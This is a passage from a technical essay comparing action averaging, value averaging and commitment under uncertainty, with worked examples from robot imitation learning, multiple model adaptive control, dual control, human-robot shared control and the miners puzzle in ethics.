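# Why averaging over hypotheses can produce actions worse than committing to any one

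## What it means to average over hypotheses

An agent that is unsure which of several hypotheses is true still has to act. A *hypothesis* here is one candidate account of the facts, of what a person wants, or of what is morally right, and the agent's *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability the agent assigns it. A common response is to average. The agent works out what follows from each hypothesis, weights each result by its credence in that hypothesis, and acts on the mean. Forecasters, control engineers and moral philosophers all have procedures of this form, but they do not all average the same thing, and some of the averages lead to worse actions than following any single hypothesis would.

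A simple case comes from robotics. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe demonstrators who avoid a tree by turning left or right with equal probability. A learner that can represent only one cluster of actions interpolates between the two and drives into the trunk. The case is easier to study with numbers attached. Let the vehicle's sideways position, as it draws level with the tree, be −1 if it passes on the left and +1 if it passes on the right, and let the tree fill the space between −0.5 and +0.5. The agent has two hypotheses about what its passenger wants, with these values:

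| | Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.4) | Credence-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left (−1) | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Pass right (+1) | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Crash | −100 | −100 | −100 |

*Action averaging* means taking the credence-weighted mean of the actions that are best under each hypothesis. The best action is −1 under hypothesis 1 and +1 under hypothesis 2, so the mean is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2, which is inside the tree. *Value averaging* means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted mean value. Left scores 8.4 and right 7.6, so the agent passes on the left. *Committing* means acting for a time as if one hypothesis were certainly true. Committing to the wrong hypothesis here loses 4 points, while action averaging loses 110 whichever hypothesis is true.

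Averaging actions causes a crash over a wide range of credences. If the credence in hypothesis 1 is *p*, the mean position is 1 − 2*p*, which lies inside the tree whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. At *p* = 0.5, the agent aims at the exact centre of the trunk. It avoids the tree only when it is confident enough in one hypothesis. An agent that starts out sure of one hypothesis and gradually becomes sure of the other passes through this whole range.

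Hardly anyone would steer to −0.2 on purpose; the mean usually comes from a training objective. Let $p_i$ be the credence in hypothesis $i$ and $a_i$ the action it recommends. Setting the derivative of the weighted squared error $\sum_i p_i (a-a_i)^2$ to zero shows that the single action that minimises it is the action average, $a=\sum_i p_i a_i$. *Behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy (a rule that fixes what to do in each situation) by supervised learning to copy demonstrated actions, often uses this objective, with the frequency of each demonstrated action in place of a credence. Good or demonstrated actions can form several separate clusters, called *modes*, and *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean typically belongs to none of them. In its example, a robot arm can reach one point with its joints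 in disconnected configurations, but the average joint command may not reach the point at all. Real robots can fail in this way. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a cloned policy pushed a block straight into an obstacle after demonstrations split evenly between left and right.

### Five objects of averaging

The most direct approach is to average the actions themselves. If a thermostat should be set to 18 degrees under one hypothesis and 22 under another, the agent sets it to 20. *SEERL* (2020), a method that combines several learned policies, lists this kind of averaging alongside alternatives such as density-based selection, in which the agent executes the proposed action with the most other proposals close to it. In the tree example, that rule would always output an action that some policy had proposed. Still, plain averaging is often harmless. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression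 and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reports no fall in average success when robots executed the mean of 16 sampled action sequences.

An agent can also average further upstream, over the parameters that define a policy, such as the gains of a controller or the weights of a neural network. The mean of two good settings may then be a bad one even with no obstacle in sight. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a system whose state is three numbers, which can be called $(x,y,z)$, and two feedback gains, which are matrices that turn the current state into a correction. Once the correction is applied, one step changes the state like this:

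$$\text{first gain: }(x,y,z)\to(10z,\,x,\,0),\qquad\text{second gain: }(x,y,z)\to(10y,\,0,\,x)$$

Under either gain alone, any disturbance is gone after three steps. Under the average of the two gains, each step takes the state to $(5y+5z,\,x/2,\,x/2)$, so $x$ grows fivefold every two steps and a typical disturbance grows without limit.

Averaging the weights of neural networks works in some cases and fails in others. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 networks that each solve the same number-theory task with about 99% accuracy. Along the straight line between two networks' weights, the lowest accuracy was about 44%, averaged over all 1,225 pairs. The networks compute much the same function, but neurons with the same role sit in different positions, so averaging weight by weight mixes unrelated quantities. Averaging is more likely to work when the two networks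 share a common ancestor. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interpolated between a robot policy's weights before and after fine-tuning. In unfamiliar scenes, the resulting policy had a success rate about 40% higher than the best earlier fine-tuning methods.

Common ancestry does not guarantee that averaging two models will work, however. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) averaged a model that handles images and text with a robot policy derived from it. The robot policy succeeded on 70 to 88% of manipulation tasks, depending on the task suite, but the midpoint of the two models succeeded on none. A mixture of 90% robot policy and 10% original model succeeded on only 5 to 17%. This is a weaker failure than the one at the tree, though, because the original model could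 not manipulate anything either, so the midpoint did no worse than the worse of the two models.

Predictions are a third candidate, and here it matters what kind of prediction the agent averages. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and another 50%, and the agent trusts them equally and uses 40%. If each hypothesis $i$ gives outcome $o$ the probability $P_i(o\mid a)$ after action $a$, and the hypotheses agree on the value $u(o)$ of each outcome, then

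$$\sum_i p_i \sum_o P_i(o\mid a)\,u(o)=\sum_o\Big[\sum_i p_i P_i(o\mid a)\Big]u(o).$$

Averaging the probabilities and then maximising expected value is equivalent to value averaging, but averaging point predictions is not. If one hypothesis places a tree at −1 and the other at +1, the mean prediction is a tree at 0, and a driver who swerves to avoid that position may hit the real tree.

The fourth approach is to average values. In *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021), several policies each propose an action. The agent scores each proposal by the mean of all the ensemble members' value estimates and executes the one with the highest score. A bad action between two good ones can be chosen only if a policy proposes it and the estimates overrate it. Averaging values also has a long history outside machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia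 of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, orthodox decision theory treats maximising expected utility as the rational response to uncertainty. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) extend this to moral theories, arguing that an agent should, where possible, maximise expected *choiceworthiness*, a number for how strongly a theory favours an option.

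Finally, an agent can average chances, by drawing one hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting on it. At the tree it passes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. It never crashes, because it averages probabilities rather than positions. Its expected score is 0.6 × 8.4 + 0.4 × 7.6 = 8.08, a little below the 8.4 it would get from always going left. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) describes a learner of this type, which draws one member of its ensemble per episode and follows that member's preferred actions throughout. If the agent instead drew again for each small steering movement, the lefts and rights would mostly cancel and it would end up somewhere near −0.2 after all.

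### When the mean action is safe

Let $V_i(a)$ be the value of action $a$ if hypothesis $i$ is true, so $a_i$ is the action with the highest $V_i$. The mean action is $\bar a=\sum_i p_i a_i$, and value averaging means choosing the action that maximises $W(a)=\sum_i p_i V_i(a)$.

Two conditions together make $\bar a$ safe. The set of available actions must be *convex*, which means that if two actions are available then so is everything on the line between them. And every $V_i$ must be *concave*, which means that for any two actions $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

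$$V_i(ta+(1-t)b)\;\ge\; tV_i(a)+(1-t)V_i(b).$$

Jensen's inequality extends this from two actions to any number of them. Applied to the recommended actions, it gives

$$V_i(\bar a)\;\ge\;\sum_j p_j V_i(a_j)\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

Suppose the agent draws hypothesis $j$ with probability $p_j$ and commits to it. The right-hand side is the value this agent can expect if hypothesis $i$ is true. So the mean action does at least as well as committing at random, whichever hypothesis is true. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the mean action cannot be worse than every commitment.

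The inequality holds if the tree is removed. Let the vehicle cross an open field, with $V_1(a)=10-(a+1)^2$ and $V_2(a)=10-(a-1)^2$. These functions are concave, and at −1 and +1 they give the same 10s and 6s as before. The mean action −0.2 is now worth 9.36 under hypothesis 1 and 8.56 under hypothesis 2, while random commitment gets 8.4 and 7.6 respectively. The mean action's credence-weighted value is 9.04, the highest of any position in the field, so value averaging would pick it too. With the tree back in place, the same position is worth −100 under both hypotheses, and the inequality fails by more than 100 points.

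The economist Charles Manski made the general argument for groups of people in *When consensus choice dominates individualism* (2010). He considers people who share an objective but disagree about the facts. He shows that, under the two conditions, if everyone adopts the mean of their private choices, their average payoff is at least as high as if each acted alone, in every possible state of the world. In one example, farmers choose how intensively to plant before they know the crop price. Under Manski's profit formula, a farmer who expects a price of 2 would choose an input of 1, and a farmer who expects a price of 4 would choose 3. If both choose 2 instead, their average profit rises by about 0.06 times the price, whatever the price turns out to be.

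Manski gives one medical example where actions can be averaged and one where they can't. Exercise comes in intermediate amounts, so if its benefits taper off as the amount increases, every patient should get the mean amount. But a surgeon can repair a diseased organ or transplant a new one, and there is no treatment in between.

Safety in this sense only compares the mean action with a random commitment, so a well-chosen commitment may still beat the mean action. In the open field, suppose hypothesis 2 now penalises distance nine times as heavily, so that $V_2(a)=10-9(a-1)^2$. Both functions are still concave. The mean action is still −0.2, since the recommendations and credences have not changed, but its credence-weighted value drops to about 4.4. Passing at +1 scores 7.6, and the best position, near +0.71, scores about 7.9. Action averaging uses only each hypothesis's recommended action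 and credence, so it ignores how much is at stake if the agent misses. When the values are quadratic with curvatures $k_i$, the best action is $\sum_i p_i k_i a_i / \sum_i p_i k_i$, which equals the plain mean when all the curvatures are the same.

The same inequality explains why averaged forecasts do so well. Forecasters measure loss rather than value, so the inequality favors averaging when the loss is convex. If two people guess 8 and 12 and the truth is 11, their errors are 3 and 1, or 2 on average, while the mean guess of 10 is off by 1. Manski notes that researchers long treated the accuracy of mean forecasts as a puzzle, even though it follows from Jensen's inequality for any convex loss.

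When the loss is not convex, the benefit of averaging depends on how good the members are. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that if the members are equally good in expectation and the loss is convex, adding members never raises the expected loss. Classification error, which counts a label as simply right or wrong, is not convex. With this loss, under some regularity conditions, a growing ensemble eventually keeps improving on cases where the answer it converges to is right and keeps getting worse where that answer is wrong. When Mattei and Garreau tested ensembles on telling melanomas from benign lesions in photographs, a convex loss fell steadily as they added models, but overall accuracy followed no clear pattern.

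Concavity is also hard to guarantee for an agent that acts over many steps. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs an example with only five states in which long-run value is not concave in the agent's weights for mixing its controllers. A designer who has checked concavity at single steps therefore cannot assume it holds over the whole trajectory. Without concavity, a blend loses its guarantee but can still work. With a credence of 0.9 in hypothesis 1, for example, the blend at the tree is −0.8 and the vehicle gets past.

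### Hedges and dominated options

Critics of a blended action may object that it is not the best action under any hypothesis, or that it is a *dominated option*, meaning that some other available option beats it under every hypothesis. The first objection can be true without the second. The position −0.2 is not the best action under any hypothesis, either in the open field or at the tree, but in the field it is still a good choice. At the tree it is dominated, because left beats it by 110 points under hypothesis 1 and by 106 under hypothesis 2. The agent can therefore know that choosing −0.2 there is a mistake without knowing which hypothesis is true.

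A *hedge* is an option that is best under no hypothesis but acceptable under all of them. Suppose the vehicle can also stop short of the tree, and that stopping is worth 9 under both hypotheses. Stopping is best under neither, since each has an option worth 10. But its mean value is 9, compared with 8.4 for going left, so an agent that averages values will stop. With these numbers, it stops at exactly the credences, between 0.25 and 0.75, at which an agent that averages actions crashes. The miners case, a standard puzzle in ethics, is similar, because the sensible rescue plan is best on neither guess about where the trapped men are. Manski's farmers are also in a similar position. Unless they agree to share the gains, each would rather plant the amount that looks best in their own judgment than the group's mean, even though planting the mean raises average profit at every price.

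Value averaging never selects a dominated option. If $V_i(b)>V_i(a)$ for every $i$, then $W(b)>W(a)$ whatever the credences are, so $a$ cannot have the best score. Action averaging can select a dominated option because it doesn't evaluate the action it produces.

Suppose now that stopping is worth only 7 under both hypotheses. Neither left nor right beats it under both, since left is worth 6 under hypothesis 2 and right is worth 6 under hypothesis 1. But no credence makes stopping the best choice, because for any value of *p*, either left or right has an expected value of at least 8. A lottery does beat stopping under both hypotheses, since an agent that tosses a fair coin between left and right can expect 8 under each. This is an instance of a general result in game theory. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, presents a proof that an action is a best reply to some probabilistic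 belief if and only if no lottery over actions has a strictly higher expected payoff in every case. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, credits the result for finite sets of options to Pearce in 1984 and extends it to compact sets, which include a continuous range of steering positions with its endpoints.

The theorem separates good hedges from bad ones when hypotheses take the place of an opponent's moves. Stopping is defensible if its value is 8 or more, because some credence makes it at least as good as any other action. Below 8, the coin toss dominates it. This argument assumes that the agent can randomise and values a lottery at its expected value. An agent that cannot randomise, or that minds the bad draw more than it welcomes the good one, could still stop when the value of stopping is 7, because its worst outcome would be 7 rather than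 6.

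## The case for blending actions, and its limits in feedback control

In feedback control, engineers average actions on purpose. A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and applies a correction, such as moving an aircraft's elevator, to bring the system back to the desired state. The right correction depends on facts that the designer doesn't know exactly and that may change during operation. Engineers can use a single fixed rule that tolerates every plausible case, but Greene (1978) points out in *An Analysis of the Multiple Model Adaptive Control Algorithm* that such a rule gives up performance in normal conditions to gain it in others. Alternatively, they can prepare several controllers, one for each hypothesis about the system, and adjust their influence as measurements come in.

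Kuipers and Ioannou (2010) explain in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing* why engineers blend these controllers instead of using one at a time. When the evidence lies near the border between two hypotheses, noise can make a switching controller jump back and forth, which is called chattering, and each jump disturbs the system. The designer can suppress chattering by requiring a new candidate to be clearly better before the controller switches, but then the system may stay with a poor controller even when the data favour another. A blend avoids both problems because its weights change gradually.

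Blending can also help because the hypotheses are often sample points on a continuous range, and the truth may lie between them. If one controller suits an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and another suits 300, neither is quite right at 250, and a correction halfway between the two may well be better than either. The tree example is different because no passenger wanted to go through the middle.

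### Multiple model adaptive control

The classic method of this kind is *multiple model adaptive control*, which Greene traces to Willner and, independently, to Deshpande and colleagues. It starts with a list of models of the system, each of which is a hypothesis. Each model has its own Kalman filter, a standard procedure for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. At every step, filter $i$ predicts the next measurement. The residual $r_i$ is the actual measurement minus this prediction, and it tends to be small if model $i$ is right.

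The residuals then update the credences by Bayes' rule. With one measurement per step and residuals scaled to have a variance of 1, the new credence in model $i$ is

$$P_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{P_i\,e^{-r_i^2/2}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{-r_j^2/2}}.$$

Each model $i$ also has a controller, designed as if that model were true, which turns filter $i$'s estimate of the state into a recommended correction $u_i$. The system receives the sum of these corrections weighted by the credences $P_i$, $u=\sum_i P_i u_i$. This is action averaging, with the credences revised at every step.

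The credences can change very fast. Suppose two models start with credences of 0.5 each and their residuals are 1 and 2. The ratio of the exponentials is $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, so one measurement raises the credence in the first model to 0.82. After five such measurements it is above 0.999. A credence that reached zero could never rise again, so Greene kept every credence above $10^{-50}$.

Engineers tried the method on the F-8, a jet aircraft, in a project that prompted Greene's thesis. The aircraft did not exactly match any model on the list, and the credences often swung rapidly between two models. The engineers slowed the swings by adding low-pass filters, which smooth out fast changes. They also found that performance depended considerably on which models they listed. Greene reports that other applications had produced high-amplitude *limit cycles*, which are self-sustaining oscillations.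 The trouble on the F-8 is a problem for the second argument for blending, because it arose when the true model was not on the list, which is when a blend should help.

### Bounded although every fixed blend is unstable

To find the cause, Greene simulated a simple system without noise. Its state is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both double at every step unless the controller corrects them. Model 1 assumes that only $x_1$ doubles and that $x_2$ vanishes by itself, so controller 1 corrects only $x_1$. Model 2 assumes the reverse, so controller 2 corrects only $x_2$. Each model is therefore wrong about one of the two numbers.

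In the first simulation each controller subtracts 1.62 times the number it corrects. If the weight on controller 1 stays fixed at $P$, then, once the filters have settled, one step changes the state like this:

$$x_1\to(2-1.62P)\,x_1,\qquad x_2\to\big(2-1.62(1-P)\big)\,x_2.$$

The two multipliers always add up to 2.38, so they cannot both be below 1. Every fixed blend is unstable, and so is each controller alone. In an even blend both numbers grow by 19% per step.

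Yet in the simulation the state stayed bounded. When $P$ is near 1, $x_1$ shrinks to 0.38 of its size at each step while $x_2$ doubles. Model 1 keeps predicting that $x_2$ will vanish, so its residuals grow until the credence swings to model 2. Controller 2 then shrinks $x_2$ while $x_1$ doubles, until the credence swings back. During each phase the product $x_1x_2$ is multiplied by a factor of 0.38 × 2 = 0.76 at each step, so it shrinks. The peaks stayed at about 17 and the swings came further apart. When Greene lowered the gain to 1.5, the factor became exactly 1 and the oscillation repeated unchanged. At 1.4 the factor is 1.2, and the swings grew without limit, although that gain would still have stabilised the model Greene designed it for.

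The credences spent most of their time close to 0 or 1, so blending does not explain this survival. In effect, the controller committed to one wrong hypothesis until the evidence against it became overwhelming, and then committed to the other. Greene's experiments with modified versions support this. Multiplying the residuals by ten, which makes the credences swing sooner, cut the peaks from about 17 to about 1.6, though Greene warns that it would also make the controller more sensitive to noise. Greene also argues, without a detailed analysis, that low-pass filters of the kind used on the F-8 should raise the peaks, because they delay the swing while the uncorrected number keeps doubling.

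A true blend does much worse. If the credences start equal and $x_1=x_2$, the two models are equally wrong at every step, so the credences never change. The controller keeps applying an even blend, and the state grows exponentially. Greene notes that engineers often start such systems with equal credences.

These results come from a system with two numbers, two models and no noise, and Greene presents the wider lessons as extrapolation. Greene also describes when the method should work. If every fixed blend is stable, the state decays to zero however the credences change. Good performance is also likely if a short list of models covers the possibilities well, as when a machine's components can fail in only a few known ways.

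### Two good controllers with a bad average

As the two gains from *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* showed, a blend can be unstable even if each controller alone removes any disturbance in three steps. Written as matrices that carry the state from one step to the next, the two controlled systems and their mean are

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&10\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&10&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \tfrac12(M_1+M_2)=\begin{pmatrix}0&5&5\\0.5&0&0\\0.5&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

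Averaging the gains has the same effect as averaging these matrices. An *eigenvalue* of such a matrix is a number $\lambda$ by which one step multiplies some nonzero state, and disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. The eigenvalues of $M_1$ and $M_2$ solve $\lambda^3=0$, so they are all 0. The eigenvalues of the mean solve $\lambda^3-5\lambda=0$, so they are 0 and $\pm\sqrt5$ (about ±2.24). If the penalty for a controller is the sum of squared states and corrections over all time, both controllers have a finite penalty and their mean has an infinite one.

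An uneven blend is hardly better. With weight $w$ on the first gain, the nonzero eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2=20w(1-w)$, so the blend is unstable whenever $w$ lies between about 0.05 and 0.95. The example is so damaging because each controller works on the actual system by itself, and an agent that picked one blindly would be fine.

The agent would have to keep to its choice, though. One step under $M_2$ followed by one under $M_1$ takes $(x,y,z)$ to $(10x,10y,0)$, so alternating at every step makes the state grow tenfold every two steps, faster than under the average. So the engineers' worry about rapid switching is justified here too. An agent that holds either controller for three steps in a row avoids this problem.

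Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, study single-input linear systems. The set of gains that stabilise such a system is connected, so a designer can move gradually from one stabilising gain to another without losing stability. But the set is not convex in general, so the average of two stabilising gains can fail to stabilise the system. Second-order continuous-time systems are an exception. Such a system is stable when two coefficients are both positive, and these depend linearly on the gain, so averaging two stabilising gains keeps both coefficients positive.

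At order three the coefficients are $c_2$, $c_1$ and $c_0$, and stability also requires that $c_2c_1>c_0$. Averaging may not preserve an inequality that contains a product. The values (1, 1, 0.9) and (10, 10, 99) both satisfy it, but their mean, (5.5, 5.5, 49.95), does not, because 5.5 × 5.5 is only 30.25.

### Acting to learn

A blend can also fail without making anything unstable, by preventing the agent from learning which hypothesis is true. Suppose a state $x$ follows the rule

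$$x'=x+bu+\text{noise},$$

where $u$ is the agent's correction and the noise is small, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. The state starts at 10, and each step costs the square of the new state. The agent knows that $b$ is either +1 or −1, at even odds, so it does not know which way its own control pushes.

The best correction is −10 if $b=+1$ and +10 if $b=-1$. The average is 0, so a blending agent does nothing, and the state stays near 10 at a cost of about 100 per step. Doing nothing also produces the same measurements under both hypotheses, so the credences stay at one half and the next blend is 0 again.

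An agent does better by committing to one hypothesis. If it acts as if $b=+1$, it brings the state to about 0 half the time. Otherwise it pushes the state to 20, at a cost of 400, but that reveals the sign of $b$, and the next correction brings the state back to 0. A small probe works even better. With $u=1$, the state moves to about 11 or about 9. The difference is twenty times the standard deviation of the noise, so the agent can identify the sign and then remove nearly all the error in one step.

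| Plan | Cost of the first step | Cost afterwards | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (*u* = 0) | 100 | 100 at every step | grows without limit |
| Commit (*u* = −10), then correct | 0 or 400 | about 0 | about 200 |
| Probe (*u* = 1), then correct | 121 or 81 | about 0 | about 101 |

This case is harder on averaging than the tree, because value averaging can fail in it as well. If the agent scores each correction by its expected cost at the next step alone, then, leaving out the noise, the score is

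$$\tfrac12(10+u)^2+\tfrac12(10-u)^2=100+u^2,$$

which is lowest at $u=0$. Looking one step ahead, the agent sees the price of a probe, which is 1 point, and none of its benefit.

The agent can avoid this problem by scoring whole plans, which specify what to do now and what to do after each possible measurement. If $N$ steps remain, doing nothing costs about $100N$, while a probe that stands out clearly from the noise costs about $100+u^2$ in total, because it reduces the cost of later steps to almost zero. Probing is therefore better as soon as two steps remain. This is still value averaging, since the agent weights the cost of each plan by its credences, but the average now includes the effect of what the agent will learn. Control engineers call this approach *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and tests it.

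With only one step left, there is no later step in which to use new information, so $u=0$ is the best choice. This fits Willner's proof, reported by Greene, that the blend in multiple model adaptive control is optimal for the final step of a task. Willner could not extend the proof to earlier steps. Planning to gain information is difficult, however, because the number of possible futures grows quickly with the horizon. Greene says that nobody had found the optimal controller for the general problem and that it would probably be far too complex to use.

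### Sharing control between a person and a robot

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm or a wheelchair while software helps. The software does not know exactly where the person wants to go, and the person's commands may be clumsy. The usual method is *linear blending*, which executes

$$u=K_h u_h+K_R u_R,\qquad K_h+K_R=1,$$

where $u_h$ is the person's command and $u_R$ is the robot's. *SAPS* (2026) credits Dragan and Srinivasa with formalising this approach, and itself blends a person's commands with the actions of a large pretrained robot model. In the system described in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), the robot keeps credences over the person's possible goals, picks the likeliest goal, plans for that one and then blends the resulting action with the person's command. It commits about the goal and averages about the action. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for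 Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) instead makes the robot's share of control depend on how spread out its credences are.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, objects that linear blending assumes a single mode. Trautman starts from a more general method, in which the software keeps one probability distribution over the paths the person may want and another over the paths that are good for the robot. It then picks the most probable pair of paths after weighting each pair by how well the two paths agree. If the software takes the person's command at face value and describes the robot's good paths by a single bell curve, the result is exactly a linear blend. The weight on the person's command grows with the width of the curve, which measures how flexible the robot's plan is. If either distribution has several modes, the linear blend is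 in general no longer the best answer.

In the tree example, suppose the person steers right, towards +1, while the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing left and 0.4 to passing right. Linear blending uses only the robot's most probable option, −1, and with equal weights it steers to 0, the centre of the trunk. Giving the robot nearly all the weight would override the person's safe choice, while giving the person nearly all of it would provide no help. Trautman's method keeps both of the robot's options and multiplies each probability by an agreement factor, such as $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the person's command. Left falls to 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.08, and right stays at 0.4, so the vehicle passes on the right. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) likewise treats users' multi-modal behaviour as the main difficulty in planning for shared control.

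Trautman did no experiments in 2015. Two years later, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, compared the two methods in a wheelchair simulator. Ten able-bodied participants drove through a tight corridor, an open space and a narrow doorway, using a joystick, switches in a headrest, or a tube that they operated by sipping and puffing. The mean numbers of collisions with the two harder interfaces were:

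| | No help | Linear blending | Probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both kinds of help significantly reduced collisions, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. The probabilistic method did better on average with the sip-and-puff switch and linear blending did better with the head switches, so Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two methods performed similarly.

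That result is weaker than the theory might lead one to expect, and two details of the experiment suggest why. The linear blend gave the software more weight as the wheelchair neared an obstacle, up to almost full control, so it did little averaging near obstacles, where averaging is dangerous. The probabilistic method was also at a disadvantage because its obstacle map was too coarse for the tightest gaps.

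Another approach keeps the linear blend and corrects its output. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) pass a robot arm's blended command through a filter that searches for the joint positions that best follow the command without breaking a safety rule. The rule limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle, and the limit drops as the arm gets closer.

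In simulations without a person, Guler and colleagues compared the filter with a method that only penalizes being close to obstacles. With the filter, the arm spent less time in contact with obstacles, and the contacts were shallower. The number of collisions hardly differed, at 16.8 against 19.3 in a shelf-like frame and 2.1 against 1.6 among moving obstacles. Some collisions remained because the software applies the rule approximately and in discrete steps.

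Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to put three cubes into a basket. Blending without a filter, or with only the penalty, led to more collisions than steering without help. Adding the filter to the blend reduced collisions, but using the filter without blending led to the fewest. Participants rated the filtered blend highest on average, though no difference between systems was statistically significant. This is decent evidence for the filter and rather poor evidence for the blend. A filter of this kind also does not choose between modes. At the tree, it would move a blended command of −0.2 to the nearest permitted position, at the left edge of the trunk, whichever side the person wanted.

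### Mixing only adequate controllers

Kuipers and Ioannou propose addressing the problem before blending. The designer divides the range of an unknown parameter into overlapping parts and prepares one controller for each part. Each controller must perform adequately throughout its part. While the system runs, an estimator tracks the parameter. If the estimate lies in only one part, that part's controller acts alone. If it lies in an overlap, the system mixes the controllers for the overlapping parts, with weights that change smoothly as the estimate moves.

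For example, suppose a system follows $dy/dt=\theta y+u$, with $\theta$ somewhere between 0 and 5, and the controller applies $u=-ky$. The state then changes at the rate $\theta-k$, which the designer wants to keep between −5 and −1. A gain of 3 achieves that for $\theta$ from 0 to 2, and a gain of 6 achieves it for $\theta$ from 1 to 5. If the estimate is 1.5, the two gains give rates of −1.5 and −4.5, and any mixture gives an acceptable rate in between. If the estimate is 4, the gain of 3 would make the state grow, so blending gives it no weight. Ordinary multiple model adaptive control would still include it in proportion to its credence.

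In this example the rate depends linearly on the gain, so mixing two adequate controllers is safe. In more complex systems it may not be, as $M_1$ and $M_2$ show. Kuipers and Ioannou therefore require that every permitted mixture stabilises the system at the estimated parameter value. The designer can check this directly or use a construction called Q-blending, which mixes the controllers in a transformed form so that the controlled system's response is the weighted mean of the responses under the separate controllers. If each response is stable and within the performance limit, so is their mean, which makes the set of good controllers convex in this form.

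The stability proof also assumes that the system is linear, with one input and one output, and that the designer knows its order. The unknown parameters must be constant and lie in a known, bounded, convex set, and it must be possible to stabilise the system at every point in that set. The estimator must keep its estimates inside the set and stop adjusting them when its error is zero, and the mixing weights must vary smoothly. Under these conditions, with no noise, disturbances or unmodelled behaviour, the system settles to zero. If the unmodelled behaviour is small enough, everything stays bounded even with noise and disturbances, and the mean squared error is of the same order as the imperfections.

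These assumptions exclude the problem of the unknown sign, because a convex set that contains both −1 and +1 also contains 0, where the control has no effect and so cannot stabilise the system. The proof also does not establish that the estimate will converge to the true parameter. Convergence requires the input to vary enough to be informative. If it does not, Kuipers and Ioannou suggest adding an extra signal, which serves the same purpose as the probe.

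Kuipers and Ioannou tested the method in simulation on two carts joined by a spring of unknown stiffness. They compared it with a switching controller and a credence-weighted controller, a modern descendant of multiple model adaptive control. The results give some support to the engineers' original argument. The switching controller often changed its choice several times before it had reliable data, which produced large initial swings, and it could keep switching when the stiffness lay near the border between two models. The credence-weighted controller started most smoothly when the stiffness was near the end of its range, but it performed badly when disturbances were much stronger than its models assumed. The new method coped with both situations. Kuipers and Ioannou acknowledge that it may respond more slowly than a switching controller when the system changes abruptly, and they suggest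 that a future controller should switch after large changes and mix after small ones.

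## The case for averaging values and choosing once

The controllers in the previous section mixed corrections first and evaluated the mixture, if at all, afterwards. Value averaging reverses the order: the agent first works out the score $W(a)$ of every available option and then carries out the winner undiluted. The central argument for doing this takes one line. If $a^*$ is the option with the highest score and $a_j$ is the best option under hypothesis $j$, then

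$$W(a^*)\ \ge\ W(a_j)\qquad\text{for every } j,$$

because $a_j$ is one of the options that the agent has scored. Committing to a hypothesis can therefore equal $a^*$ but never beat it. The same holds for the mean action, if it is available, and for picking a hypothesis at random, since the expected score of a lottery cannot exceed the best score in it. Unlike the guarantee for action averaging, this result doesn't depend on convexity or concavity, so it holds with the tree in place.

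The result can also be put in terms of losses. If hypothesis $i$ is true, an agent that chooses $a$ loses $V_i(a_i)-V_i(a)$ compared with the best it could have done. Its expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\big[V_i(a_i)-V_i(a)\big]=\sum_i p_iV_i(a_i)-W(a).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the highest score also has the lowest expected loss. At the tree, the expected loss is 1.6 for passing left and 2.4 for passing right. If stopping is worth 9 under both hypotheses, its loss is 1 under both.

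The advantage of averaging values is an expected one, calculated from the agent's own credences, and does not guarantee a better result in any given case. With no option to stop, an agent that averages values passes left. If hypothesis 2 is true, it gets 6, while an agent committed to hypothesis 2 gets 10. Over many independent choices with similar stakes, an agent can expect its average result to come close to its average score, but only if its credences are accurate. If hypothesis 1 is true in only 30% of such cases, rather than the 60% the agent assumes, always passing left earns 7.2 on average and always passing right earns 8.8.

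### The miners and the three drugs

The miners case is the standard example of a good choice that is certainly not the best one. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, credit it to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. A hundred miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is coming. A rescuer can block one shaft, which saves everyone if the miners are in it and drowns everyone if they are in the other. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts flood partly and ten miners die.

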